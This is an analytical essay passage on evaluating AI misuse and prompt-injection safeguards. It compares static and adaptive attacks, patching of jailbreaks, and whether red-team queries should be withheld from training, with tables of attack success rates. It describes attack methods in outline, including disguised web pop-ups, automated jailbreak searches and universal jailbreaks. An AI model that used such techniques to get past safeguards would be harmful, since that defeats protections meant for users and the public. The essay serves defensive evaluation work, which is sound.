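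A static test had made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. It used 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, all involving tools absent from the adversarial training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that, without the renewed attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The average of 42% is a fairer comparison with the 18% than 94.6%, which is the success rate of the best attack on the more vulnerable tool.

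Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient. They used the same three attack methods in training and testing, and nobody can list every possible attack, so they can't say how well the model is protected against other methods. They recommend several layers of defence. Adding the prompt warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%, though they suspect the warning suits their simple test scenarios and might do worse in complex ones.

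### When the training attacks are too alike

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures partly to training data that covers too few attack strategies. Using an automated attacker to write more examples may not help, because once it finds a strategy that works, its reward encourages it to vary that strategy instead of looking for others.

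Training a small model, Qwen3 4B, on automatically generated attacks, which clustered around two templates, raised the success rate of one unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. But that family was an exception, and even this narrow training gave some protection against other unseen attacks. The average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of a new adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40%.

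In another experiment, they rewarded the automated attacker for variety as well as success and repeatedly trained new defenders on its output. The success rate of an unseen attack against these defenders fell from 50% to 20% over the run. Without the reward for variety, it rose from 20% to 25%. The trends support their explanation, but the final rates were close.

He and colleagues also compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of seven existing defences. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3 4B and by 11.5 percentage points on a version of Llama. However, the team ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the model was vulnerable in them. Some of the increase may therefore come from easier cases, and running the static attacks on the same 40 would show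 how much.

RETA combines training on varied attacks with a check that each action serves the user's task. Its developers tested it against six adaptive attacks, and each succeeded less than 10% of the time. The average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. If each attack ran on 40 cases, those averages would equal 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, so RETA needs testing by people who didn't build it.

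A defence can also fail against a new kind of attack before any attacker has adapted to the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that browse the web. On an older benchmark, where pop-ups openly stated the attacker's instructions, a detector called WARD reduced successful attacks on one type of agent from 35% to zero. The researchers then built pop-ups that looked like ordinary site notices and hid the harmful destination in the page's code. These pop-ups were not designed to beat WARD, but they succeeded 88.7% and 87.0% of the time against two versions of it, compared with 89.3% without a defence.

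Adaptation mattered more for SnapGuard, another detector. It held the new pop-ups to a 15.9% success rate, mostly because it flagged the pages as too visually simple. After at most ten rounds of revision by a small language model, the success rate was 80.6%. Nasr and colleagues' attackers could make a much greater effort than this.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also fine-tuned WARD on their attack pages, much as a developer might train a safeguard on its red team's queries. The success rate of those attacks fell to zero, but the retrained detector flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1%. The zero success rate therefore shows little by itself. Measuring how well the retrained detector resists an attacker who adapts would require a new search for attacks against it.

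### From prompt injection to misuse

Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, where the user is the victim, rather than misuse, where the user is the attacker. He and colleagues point out that an assistant should often refuse a jailbreak, but should still finish the user's task when it meets an injected instruction.

Some injection defences therefore have no direct equivalent for misuse. RETA checks whether an action serves the user's request, which doesn't help if the request itself is harmful. StruQ, another of the 12 defences, trains the model to treat instructions from the user differently from text in retrieved data, but a misuser's request comes through the trusted channel.

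An injection attacker prepares a text in advance and usually can't see the conversation it will enter, while a misuser can read every reply and change approach partway through. However, the developer can watch the misuser's account and ban it. Shi and colleagues think jailbreaks are easier to search for automatically, because many different replies count as success, while their injections had to produce one exact action. In Clymer and colleagues' evaluation, though, the grading makes success harder than in a typical jailbreak test.

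Success rates for injection are therefore a poor guide to success rates for misuse. The reason for adaptive testing also applies to misuse, because in both cases a model has to judge text chosen by an opponent who can try again. The two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed in the same way as the others.

### How much of the gap is overfitting?

Adaptive attacks usually succeed more often than static ones, but overfitting does not explain the whole difference, because some of the original tests were too weak to show much. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) note that the developers of StruQ and a related defence, SecAlign, had relied mainly on a single injected instruction. Both defences proved vulnerable even to existing attacks, and more so to adaptive ones.

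Nasr and colleagues also attacked models without any added defence, which makes it possible to separate the weakness of a static test from the effect of training. The table gives attack success rates before and after adding each defence. The last column shows how much more the static rate fell than the adaptive rate, the same measure of overfitting used earlier for red teams.

| Model and defence | Trained on attacks? | Static attack, before / after | Search attack, before / after | Extra fall in static rate |
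|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | No | 30% / 28% | 100% / 99% | 1 point |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Prompt Sandwiching | No | 30% / 21% | 100% / 95% | 4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | No | 30% / 0% | 100% / 89% | 19 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PromptGuard | Yes | 30% / 26% | 100% / 94% | −2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | Yes | 30% / 0% | 100% / 71% | 1 point |
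| Llama 3.3 70B with MetaSecAlign's training | Yes | 35% / 5% | 100% / 96% | 26 points |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither could have overfitted through training, yet the success rates of static and adaptive attacks differed by more than 70 points against each. Almost all of that difference was also present without the defence, because the adaptive search was a much stronger attack than the static one.

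MetaSecAlign shows the clearest sign of possible overfitting. Its static and adaptive rates were 91 points apart in this test, but the two attacks also differed by 65 points on the original Llama, so overfitting could explain at most the remaining 26 points. MELON, which involves no training on attacks, shows a similar pattern at 19 points. Attributing the 26 points to overfitting therefore requires ruling out another explanation, that a defence may suit a well-known benchmark because of how its designers built it.

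These success rates probably understate what the defences achieved against the search attack. The attack succeeded every time against the undefended models, so a defence could make it harder without lowering its success rate. MetaSecAlign's training raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 14 to 37, and PIGuard raised it from 13 to 46.

The static attack was also too weak to reveal much overfitting. It worked only 30% or 35% of the time before training, so its success rate could not fall by more than 30 or 35 points. Google DeepMind's old attacks are more informative because they started at 92%, about as high as the 89% average for fresh attacks on Gemini 2.0. After training, the success rate fell by 74 points for the old attacks and 47 for fresh ones, and a weak starting attack can't explain that 27-point difference.

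Overfitting is one explanation for those 27 points. Another is that attacks developed on one model often work less well on a different one, and Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in more than its adversarial training. The two sets of tests also used different mixes of tools and private data. Results for a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would help separate these causes, but Shi and colleagues did not report any.

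The case for adaptive testing is therefore stronger than the case that training on known attacks causes large overfitting. A red team whose queries have entered training can also adapt, so its new attacks should give less misleading results than a rerun of its old queries. How much less misleading depends on whether the team can find new methods as quickly as outsiders can. It might, since the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* broke most defences without any strategy that Nasr and colleagues recognised as completely new.

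## Why is patching allowed, and how should it be scored?

The rule on red-team queries makes an exception for vulnerability patching because real attackers will face patches too. A jailbreak that an attacker finds after release may be patched within a day, so a test that let red teamers keep using theirs for months would make the deployed system look weaker than it is.

This justifies patching in the test only if patching works the same way there as in deployment. The developer must not detect jailbreaks more reliably or respond to them faster in the test than it would in deployment, and must retrain the safeguards in the same way.

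### Detection, delay and retraining

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example learns of jailbreaks from its output classifiers and the internet as well as from its bounty programme.

Developers can't find every jailbreak with output classifiers. These classifiers block the harmful replies they recognise, so most of the attacks they flag have already failed. If a jailbreak also gets past the output classifier, the developer learns of it only when the classifier catches a later use, or when someone posts, reports or sells it. In the test, red teamers submit their successful jailbreaks for grading, so the developer learns of each one immediately. Patching all of them therefore assumes that the developer would detect every successful jailbreak in deployment.

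The delay also differs. Clymer and colleagues keep the daily patch in the evaluation but add another as soon as a red teamer has fulfilled three requests. Without the extra patch, a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests in a day, while a novice would spend most of the day acting on the first few answers. In their example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. With the extra patch, each jailbreak should give a red teamer about as many answers as a novice could use before the daily patch.

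Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative, but it makes patching faster in the test than in deployment. If the limit of three a day is wrong, the tested safeguards are stronger than the deployed ones. An attacker who expects a patch tomorrow has good reason to ask all his questions today and use the answers later. This works for questions he can list in advance, but not for questions that depend on how earlier steps turned out. The threat specialists therefore need to check how many of the listed requests an attacker could ask early.

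Engineers also have to retrain the safeguard on the red team's jailbreaks the same way they do on any others. If they write extra examples by hand for the red team's jailbreaks but leave the rest to an automated process, the test will overestimate how well ordinary patches work.

### One universal jailbreak, day by day

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker needs answers to 20 harmful requests and can use three a day. On day 1 he finds a universal jailbreak. Whenever a patch stops his current jailbreak, he needs four days of work to find another.

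| What the developer and attacker do | Fulfilled on day 1 | Fulfilled by day 7 | All 20 fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never patches | 3 | 20 | Day 7 |
| The developer patches each jailbreak after one day | 3 | 6 | Day 31 |
| The developer patches each jailbreak after two days | 3 | 9 | Day 19 |
| The developer takes a week to notice and patch | 3 | 20 | Day 7 |
| The developer patches after one day, but the attacker asks everything at once | 20 | 20 | Day 1 |

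Daily patching forces the attacker to find seven jailbreaks instead of one, which extends a week's work to a month. An extra day of delay in patching halves that gain, and a week's delay eliminates it. A test without patching would not measure this gain, because a red teamer could use a single jailbreak for the whole list of queries.

The four days matter as much as the delay. If the attacker could repair his old jailbreak in an hour by rewording it, he would get his three answers every day despite the patches and finish on day 7. How much patching helps therefore depends on how well a patch works against attacks that differ from the example that prompted it.

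### Testing patches when jailbreaks are rare

A red team that faces strong safeguards may find only one jailbreak in months of work, so the main evaluation will provide very little evidence about patching. Clymer and colleagues suggest a separate test. The developer edits the jailbreak into N variants and gives them to N red teamers, each of whom plays someone who has a working jailbreak. The developer can then record how many requests each red teamer fulfils before a patch takes effect, and how long each takes to get past the safeguards again.

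With ten variants, the developer has ten observations of patching instead of one. This reduces the effect of luck and skill among the red teamers, but all ten variants share an attack strategy. A patch that suits this strategy will probably stop most of them, and the next jailbreak may use a different strategy. The developer could make the test more informative by starting from several unrelated jailbreaks, including old ones that still work. People who don't work on the patches should make the edits, since the patching team might favour changes it already knows how to handle.

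Developers also need to weight the results. The variants test measures what happens after someone finds a jailbreak, while the main evaluation measures how long it takes to find one. Pooling the two sets of curves without weighting them would make jailbreaks look far more common than they are.

### How far does a patch reach?

In *Rapid Response*, an early study, Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating a defence after it had seen a few successful attacks. They ran six attack strategies on one set of 100 harmful requests to produce training examples, and on a second set to test the defences against the same strategies. On a third set they ran a variant of each strategy, for example with a different encoding or a longer prompt.

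All five methods used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations of the observed attacks for each strategy. The most effective method fine-tuned an input classifier on these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts. After one example of each strategy, it cut attack success rates more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The average success rate across both tests was about 12% when the researchers repeated the original examples instead, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

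In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules from one example of each strategy. These rules cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the fine-tuned classifier did. A developer who tested patches only on the original strategies would have overrated the rules.

Peng and colleagues generated their test attacks in advance, so nobody tried to break the patched classifier. They also assumed that the developer could recognise every successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks to exploit it. In their view, patching is better suited to harms that require long use of a jailbroken system than to harms that a single answer could cause. Clymer and colleagues likewise leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

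Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how well a jailbreak detector works over months, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. With weekly retraining, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the period instead of 95.8%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It did as well when retrained on its own predictions as when retrained on correct labels.

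But about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from only 76 distinct jailbreaks. The researchers sampled these jailbreaks by their popularity on a website and paired them with different harmful requests. Much of the test therefore measured whether the detector recognised a familiar jailbreak with a new request inside it.

The retrained detector did far worse on two automated attack methods that were absent from the data. Of the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79%. This monitor takes a suspected jailbreak from an exchange that ended in a harmful reply and tries it on other harmful requests. A developer could use such a monitor to find new kinds of jailbreak to patch. A detector that retrains on its own verdicts can't do this, because it labels the attacks it misses as harmless.

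### Patching in a commercial product

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the company's guardrail, a small classifier, since April 2026. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting through and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, a checking stage keeps the most useful ones, and the system retrains the classifier on all the data kept so far.

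A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. This suggests that daily patching is realistic for a small classifier, although the developer described by Clymer and colleagues also has to update the assistant. The 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff confirm the threat, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed it. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

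Ming and colleagues tested every version on six of the threats, including ones the company had not yet patched. We can therefore compare how a patch changed the score on its own threat with how earlier patches had changed it. The table gives F1 scores on real traffic that Sangfor kept out of training. It leaves out the first threat, which had no earlier patches.

| Threat | Original guardrail | After all earlier patches | After its own patch |
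|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests disguised in mathematical notation | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Patches for known threats helped only a little against the next one, raising the score by 3 to 11 points, while the threat's own patch raised it by 11 to 74. This is unsurprising for the first three threats, which are new subjects rather than new ways of evading safeguards, but the pattern also holds for the two jailbreak techniques.

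The patches helped against other versions of the same technique. After the patch for mathematical notation, the score on a published attack of that kind rose from 77.3% to 92.4%, though the guardrail had not trained on it. The final scores may slightly overstate how well the patches work, because Sangfor appears to have used the same tests to decide whether a version of the guardrail needed more training. Several of the researchers also work for Sangfor.

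*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) is a guardrail that retrains when prompts look unlike its training data. Its detector missed the two kinds of misinformation because their wording looked ordinary, so the guardrail never learned to block them. Sangfor, by contrast, relies on staff and customers to notice many threats, and it keeps the human check partly to stop attackers from corrupting the training data with false examples.

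### When patching fits the safeguards to the red team

The exception for patching has no time limit. Because the red team keeps working after release, each successful query can enter training through a patch. After some months, the safeguards may have trained on every successful red-team attack. The rule would then exclude only the failed attacks, which are less useful for training.

This need not bias the result for an attacker whose jailbreaks the developer keeps finding, because he faces patches against his own methods, as a red teamer does. But when other attackers start later, existing patches will block their methods only where they overlap with ones the developer already knows. A red teamer who has worked for six months therefore resembles an attacker whom the developer has caught repeatedly over that time, and is a poor stand-in for a novice who starts today.

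Suppose, with invented numbers, that each red teamer starts with six working methods and needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak. After six months of patches, none of those methods works, and finding a new jailbreak takes 300 hours. A newcomer also knows six methods, but the red team had used four of them, so two still work. If search time is inversely proportional to the number of working methods, the newcomer needs 90 hours. The patches have tripled the newcomer's search time, but a developer who relies on the old red team's 300 hours would overstate it more than threefold.

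Red teamers who share a system also face patches for one another's jailbreaks. This is realistic if the developer would patch at a similar rate in deployment. But patching could be much faster during red teaming if the team is large and the developer sees every successful jailbreak.

The bounty programme makes the problem harder to see. Clymer and colleagues list it as a source of patches but also suggest it could serve as the continuing evaluation. If reports become rarer, the safeguards may have improved, or the regular participants may have run out of ideas or lost interest. Some may also hold back a good jailbreak because they expect the developer to patch it as soon as they report it. But a bounty also attracts new people, and their results are more informative than the total number of reports.

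The developer should still patch every serious jailbreak in the live system, because leaving a known one open to keep a test clean would put people at risk. To protect the score, it can bring in red teamers for each new measurement whose queries have never been used in a patch, and count the hours they need to find a jailbreak. Their early results best represent new attackers, because few patches have yet been made against their own methods.

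To measure patching itself, the developer can run its ordinary monitoring on the red team's traffic without telling the monitoring staff which accounts are the red team's. It would then patch a separate test copy of the system, after the usual delay, against only the jailbreaks that this monitoring caught, so any it missed would stay usable, as they would in deployment. This takes fairly few resources for a small classifier but many if the developer also has to maintain a second version of the assistant.

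### Rerunning an attack and searching for a new one

After a patch, the developer can rerun the reported jailbreak to check that it no longer works. This can catch mistakes in the patch, but it doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find another jailbreak. To measure that, someone has to search the patched system for new ones.

In software repair, a patch can stop the original attack and still fail against others. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed a program's code to stop an AI attacker, which still won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found another attack that worked. The rounds were not independent trials, and users of a hosted assistant normally can't read its patches, so the success rate would not carry over to misuse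 safeguards. *P2Patch* (2026) tested repairs with held-out attacks and found that some repairs had passed their own checks but left other routes of attack open. Fourteen of the gaps it identified were ones that the software's maintainers closed after the original fix, in some cases more than nine years later.

Public accounts of AI safeguards often report the patch but give little information about any later search for new attacks. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant launched in 2025 that can use a web browser and other tools, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. VentureBeat reports that 16 biosafety researchers submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that red teams found seven universal exploits. OpenAI made fixes before launch. The article also cites 95% performance against irrelevant instructions encountered while browsing,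 but that is a different threat, and the figure doesn't show how well the repaired biological safeguards would withstand new attacks.

The AI Security Institute had unusually good access. According to OpenAI, its testers could use unreleased safeguards and models with some protections removed, read the reasoning of the internal safety monitors, and switch off parts of the system. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that the institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. But OpenAI's improved monitoring was tested on universal jailbreaks that the institute had already found. Good results on those would show that the repairs worked, but not how well the monitoring would handle new attacks from the institute.

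Fast repairs don't settle this either. LLMBase reports that OpenAI resolved issues from its work with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within one business day. This is useful evidence about how quickly reported issues can be fixed, but CAISI was testing the security of AI agents, not safeguards against biological misuse.

The Decoder reports that the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how effective the final version was. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before the updates, and we have no equivalent figure for the version users received.

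Anthropic, by contrast, ran new red teaming after redesigning its classifiers. The results were imprecise, but they measured something that rerunning the old attacks would have missed.

GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of testing before launch. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, and the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones. If OpenAI patched the safeguards between rounds, each round after the first was a new search for jailbreaks against the updated version.

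The patches may have been useful even though every round produced new jailbreaks, because each jailbreak may have taken more work than the last. Attack methods also improve. Davies emphasises in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences get better, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. To judge the patches for GPT-5.6, we would need to know how many hours each round took and whether the testers had improved their methods between rounds.

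## What does withholding red-team queries cost?

Early red teaming was partly a way of finding training data. In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* defined it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. The researchers also released their attacks, partly so that others could use them to build classifiers. A developer who keeps red-team queries out of safeguard training gives up some of this training data.

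### Llama 2 and its 90% figure

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of language models, describes the older practice. More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They worked in subteams, each focused on one category of risk or one kind of attack. After each exercise, Meta used the data for fine-tuning and for feedback training, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers.

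Meta then tested each new version on the prompts that had succeeded in earlier exercises, and on average the new versions rejected 90% of them. This is a useful check on the repairs but a poor estimate of protection against new attackers, because Meta had trained on data from the same exercises.

The way Meta selected the prompts also inflates the figure. Every prompt had already worked at least once, and models often answer the same prompt differently on different tries. If, hypothetically, each prompt drew a harmful answer half the time, half of them would appear fixed when rerun on the unchanged model. Rerunning the prompts on the old version as well would show how much of the 90% came from this effect.

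*Llama 2* also reports how many successful prompts each red teamer wrote per hour. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time per success rose from 33 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. This measure is closer to what a safety case needs, because people had to find new prompts for each version. The improvement was fourfold over several rounds, whereas the rerun suggested tenfold with each new version. Even the fourfold figure could be too high if the same people came back with methods that Meta had already trained against. In its account of the exercises, Meta doesn't say whether they did.

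### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests of the company's most capable widely released model. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers, models that write jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that hadn't generated any training data. OpenAI also kept the attackers for its multi-turn test out of training, and describes them as quite different from the training attackers. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test, which OpenAI ran without its classifiers and other production safeguards.

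The held-out half of the fixed prompts is informative only if the developer scores it separately. For example, a hypothetical model that refused 100% of the familiar attacks and 80% of the held-out ones would average 90%, which doesn't show the difference between the two.

OpenAI gives less information about attacks by human testers. It asked four private red-teaming firms to submit records of their attacks so that it could reproduce and fix any weaknesses. In its account of this testing, OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained on those records to make the fixes or kept any back for later tests. For the previous model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it improved the safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated red teaming had found.

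Anthropic lists its bug bounty programme as a risk mitigation for models under ASL-3 protections, alongside rapid response. A bounty reduces risk only if the developer acts on the reports, but the developer could do that by banning accounts or redesigning a classifier, as well as by training on them.

| System | Attacks that shaped the safeguards | Attacks for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Data from human red-team exercises | Old prompts rerun, and new human attacks on each version |
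| Gemini 2.5 | Injections found by three automated methods | New injections found by the same methods |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Synthetic examples, plus red-team data for setting one threshold | New human attacks on each version |
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacks, with the use of human attacks in training not stated | Fixed prompts, half from a held-out attacker, and held-out multi-turn attackers |

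OpenAI probably loses little by withholding an automated attacker from training, because it can use other attackers to generate as many training examples as it needs. A human expert's attack may be much harder to replace.

### How much protection is lost?

*Llama 2* calls safety a "long-tail problem", meaning the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. An expert who finds one gives the developer an example that ordinary data may lack.

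Meta also trained six versions of a model on different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, along with the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful answers. Versions trained on more safety data scored better on risky prompts and gave fewer of the worst answers, while average helpfulness stayed the same. They also refused more harmless prompts. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look harmful.

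Two hundred expert attacks would add only 0.2% to a safety dataset of that size. The effect of leaving them out depends mostly on whether the rest of the data already covers their strategies. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, one example of each strategy, plus machine-written imitations, was enough to block most further attacks of that kind. The first example of a new strategy can therefore be very valuable for training, but the fiftieth adds little.

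Unfortunately, the fiftieth example is also a poor test once the first is in the training data. A developer loses little by withholding attacks that resemble its training data, but testing on them doesn't measure how the safeguards would handle anything new. To measure that, the developer has to withhold unfamiliar attacks, which are also the ones that would have improved the safeguards most.

### Which weaknesses stay open?

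The rule allows patching, so successful queries soon enter the training data anyway. The rule mainly keeps out failed queries and perhaps near misses, such as a query that got a third of an answer. If the developer also applies the rule to examples its staff write after reading the transcripts, it gives up broader repairs to the underlying weakness.

These gaps endanger the public only after release, when outsiders can use the model. The developer then has to rely on patching, which works badly when harm can follow within hours. It also works badly when people run downloaded copies of the model, as they can with Llama 2, because the developer can't patch those copies.

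The developer could instead finish its measurements, train on the withheld attacks and then release the model. This recovers most of the lost protection, but the red team will not have tested the released version. If the extra training only strengthens the safeguards, the earlier result understates their strength. The developer would still need to check that the training had not introduced a new weakness.

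### Paying for new attacks

Few of the costs of red teaming have been published. Clymer and colleagues don't suggest amounts for contractors' wages and bonuses. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for breaking its first Constitutional Classifiers. Red teamers spent at least 1,700 hours on the final system, which would cost at least $255,000 at a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour.

Automated attacks also cost money. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI puts one part of the automated testing at about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. At a hypothetical price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the two figures would come to about $1.05 million and $300,000.

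New people may also be worse at red-teaming. The four firms that tested Astra had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, which OpenAI considers an advantage because the firms know its policies and have refined their methods. They could also see which safeguard layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

Astra's safeguards may have been too strong for the testers, or fixes made after earlier launches may have blocked their best methods. A firm that had never worked with OpenAI could help settle this, but if it also failed, its inexperience might be the reason. A developer that replaces its experienced testers just to get independent ones can therefore end up with another result that makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. It would do better to hire equally skilled independent testers and give them time to learn the system.

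That time may delay the release. Meta's repeated rounds of red teaming took several months, although that included improving the model between rounds. A delay also keeps users on the previous model, which may have weaker safeguards. OpenAI, for example, reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly cautious evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

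### Held-out attacks go stale

A held-out attack becomes less useful over time even if nobody trains on it. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower partly for this reason. Comparing Astra with those models therefore favours Astra, even on prompts from the held-out attacker. The comparison has the same selection problem as Meta's rerun of old prompts.

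OpenAI has also retired two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Astra appeared to have memorized some of the old software vulnerabilities in one benchmark of hacking ability, so OpenAI built a version using only vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

Held-out attacks go stale, so a developer that wants to keep using them must keep obtaining new ones. But staleness also limits how much training data the developer gives up, since it may as well train on attacks that are no longer very informative about the safeguards.

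### An example with 200 attacks

The numbers in this example are invented. Hired experts make 200 attacks on a model before release, using each of 20 strategies ten times, and 80 (40%) succeed. Attackers after release would succeed at the same rate. Half their attempts would use the experts' 20 strategies in equal shares, and the other half would use strategies the experts missed.

Training on a strategy cuts that strategy's success rate from 40% to 4% and has no effect on other strategies. The developer can train on all the attacks, on the 100 attacks that use ten of the strategies, or on none. For simplicity, the developer doesn't patch the model during the test.

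| What the developer does | Deployment attackers' success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on none and reruns all 200 | 40% | 40% |
| Trains on half and reruns the other half | 31% | 40% |
| Trains on all and reruns all 200 | 22% | 4% |
| Trains on all and hires a new team | 22% | 22% |

Training on all the attacks lowers the real success rate by 18 points, compared with 9 for training on half. But the rerun then misses most of the remaining risk. Of the 80 attacks that had worked, 72 now fail, so the developer could report fixing 90% of them, the same share as in *Llama 2*. But deployment attackers' success rate has fallen by less than half.

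If the developer withholds half the strategies, its test is too pessimistic because it includes only strategies absent from training. For a safety case, it is better to err in this direction. The test is also imprecise. With 100 independent attacks, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and it is probably wider here because the attacks use only ten strategies. Withholding half the queries for every strategy would be worse, because the developer would measure 4% again.

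Training on none of the 200 attacks keeps them all available for testing but leaves the safeguards no better than before. Withholding them all makes sense only if the developer can improve the safeguards with other data.

The new team makes another 200 attacks after training. In the example, the team chooses strategies in the same proportions as deployment attackers, so its results estimate the true rate of 22%, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the attacks are independent. If each attack takes five hours at $150 an hour, the team costs $150,000. Ten people working 25 hours a week would finish in four weeks.

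### Train at once or measure first?

One view is that a developer should train away every known weakness immediately. Red teaming is meant to make the system safer, and an accurate score for a weak safeguard doesn't stop an attacker. The weaknesses a red team finds may also be the ones outsiders are most likely to find.

The opposing position is that the score helps the developer decide whether to release the model. Training on the withheld attacks might block a few more attempts, but it could also inflate the score and lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Users would then face all of the remaining risk, including from strategies the red team hadn't tried.

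Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether any plausible test result would change the decision. Suppose releasing the model in the example brings benefits worth $5 million a week, and expected damage rises in proportion to the attackers' success rate. These figures are invented too, and putting a price on severe harm is contentious.

For one kind of model, safeguards are not the main barrier to severe harm, perhaps because the model adds little to what attackers can already do. Expected damage would be only $500,000 a week even if every attack succeeded. The developer should release this model whatever the attack success rate, so waiting four weeks for a new team would cost about $20 million in lost benefits without changing the decision. The developer should train on all 200 attacks immediately. Llama 2 was probably closer to this case. When Meta tested whether its models could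 help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, it described the findings as marginal and said it had mitigated them.

For another model, safeguards are the main barrier, and expected damage would be $75 million a week if every attack succeeded. Release is worthwhile only if the success rate is below about 7%. At the rerun's rate of 4%, damage would be $3 million a week, so release appears to bring a net benefit of $2 million a week. At the true rate of 22%, damage is $16.5 million a week, and release brings a net loss of $11.5 million a week. If the developer took ten weeks to notice, the mistake would cost $115 million.

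GPT-6 Astra is closer to this case. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore relies on safeguards to keep these abilities from malicious users.

Even when the stakes are high, withholding attacks from training makes sense only if the developer is prepared to delay or cancel the release when the evaluation result is bad. If the developer would release the model anyway, it is better to train on all the attacks at once, because withholding half of them would lose 9 points of protection, at a cost of $6.75 million a week.

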